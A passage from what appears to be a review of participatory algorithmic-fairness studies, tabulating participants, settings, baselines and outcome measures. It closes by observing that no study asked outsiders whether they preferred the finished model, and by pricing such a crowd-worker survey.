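| Lee and colleagues, food donations | 23 real stakeholders | Real service, past donations | Dispatchers; random choice | Fairness scores; match for each person |
| Ridge, Suggested Nonprofits | No vote; interviews with partners | Real service, in use | Earlier counts | Results in use, without a control group |
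| Nakao and colleagues, loans | 388 real participants | Model of real past loan decisions | Untouched model | Fairness scores |
| Taka and colleagues, loans | 58 and 66 real participants | Model of real loan records, no loans at stake | Untouched model | Fairness scores |
| Yokota and Nakao, job matching | 837 crowd workers | Hypothetical | Nothing | None of the four; it estimated weights |
| Luo and colleagues, EARN Fairness | 18 real participants | Model of real credit records | A calculated vote | None of the four; it studied agreement |
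| Ali and colleagues, cancer diagnosis | 10 real participants | Hypothetical | Nothing | Match, on new comparisons |
| Jung and colleagues, reoffending | 43 students | Model of real court records | Looser limits | Match, on the training data |
| Gordon and colleagues, online comments | Real raters; 18 moderators chose juries | Real comments | Standard model | Match with individual ratings |
| Robertson and colleagues, ManyFairHPO | Invented committee | Models of real records | Other search methods | Fairness scores |
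| Rahman and colleagues, eight ratios | Assumed | Models of real records | Model with no fairness term | Fairness scores |
| Vineis and colleagues, loans and home visits | Synthetic | Models of real records | Decisions from predictions alone | Fairness scores, accuracy and profit |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, four datasets | Real people's earlier choices | Simulated decisions | Other ways of combining preferences | Match with estimated preferences |

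None of these studies asked people who had taken no part whether they preferred the finished model, and the only one that reported results from actual use did not hold a vote. Collecting results from actual use is slow and expensive, but asking outsiders whether they prefer the model is not. At the $2.42 that Yokota and Nakao paid each crowd worker, asking 200 people would cost less than $500. Crowd workers would be a poor substitute for the lender's own applicants, but their answers would still provide more evidence about outside approval than anyone has now.
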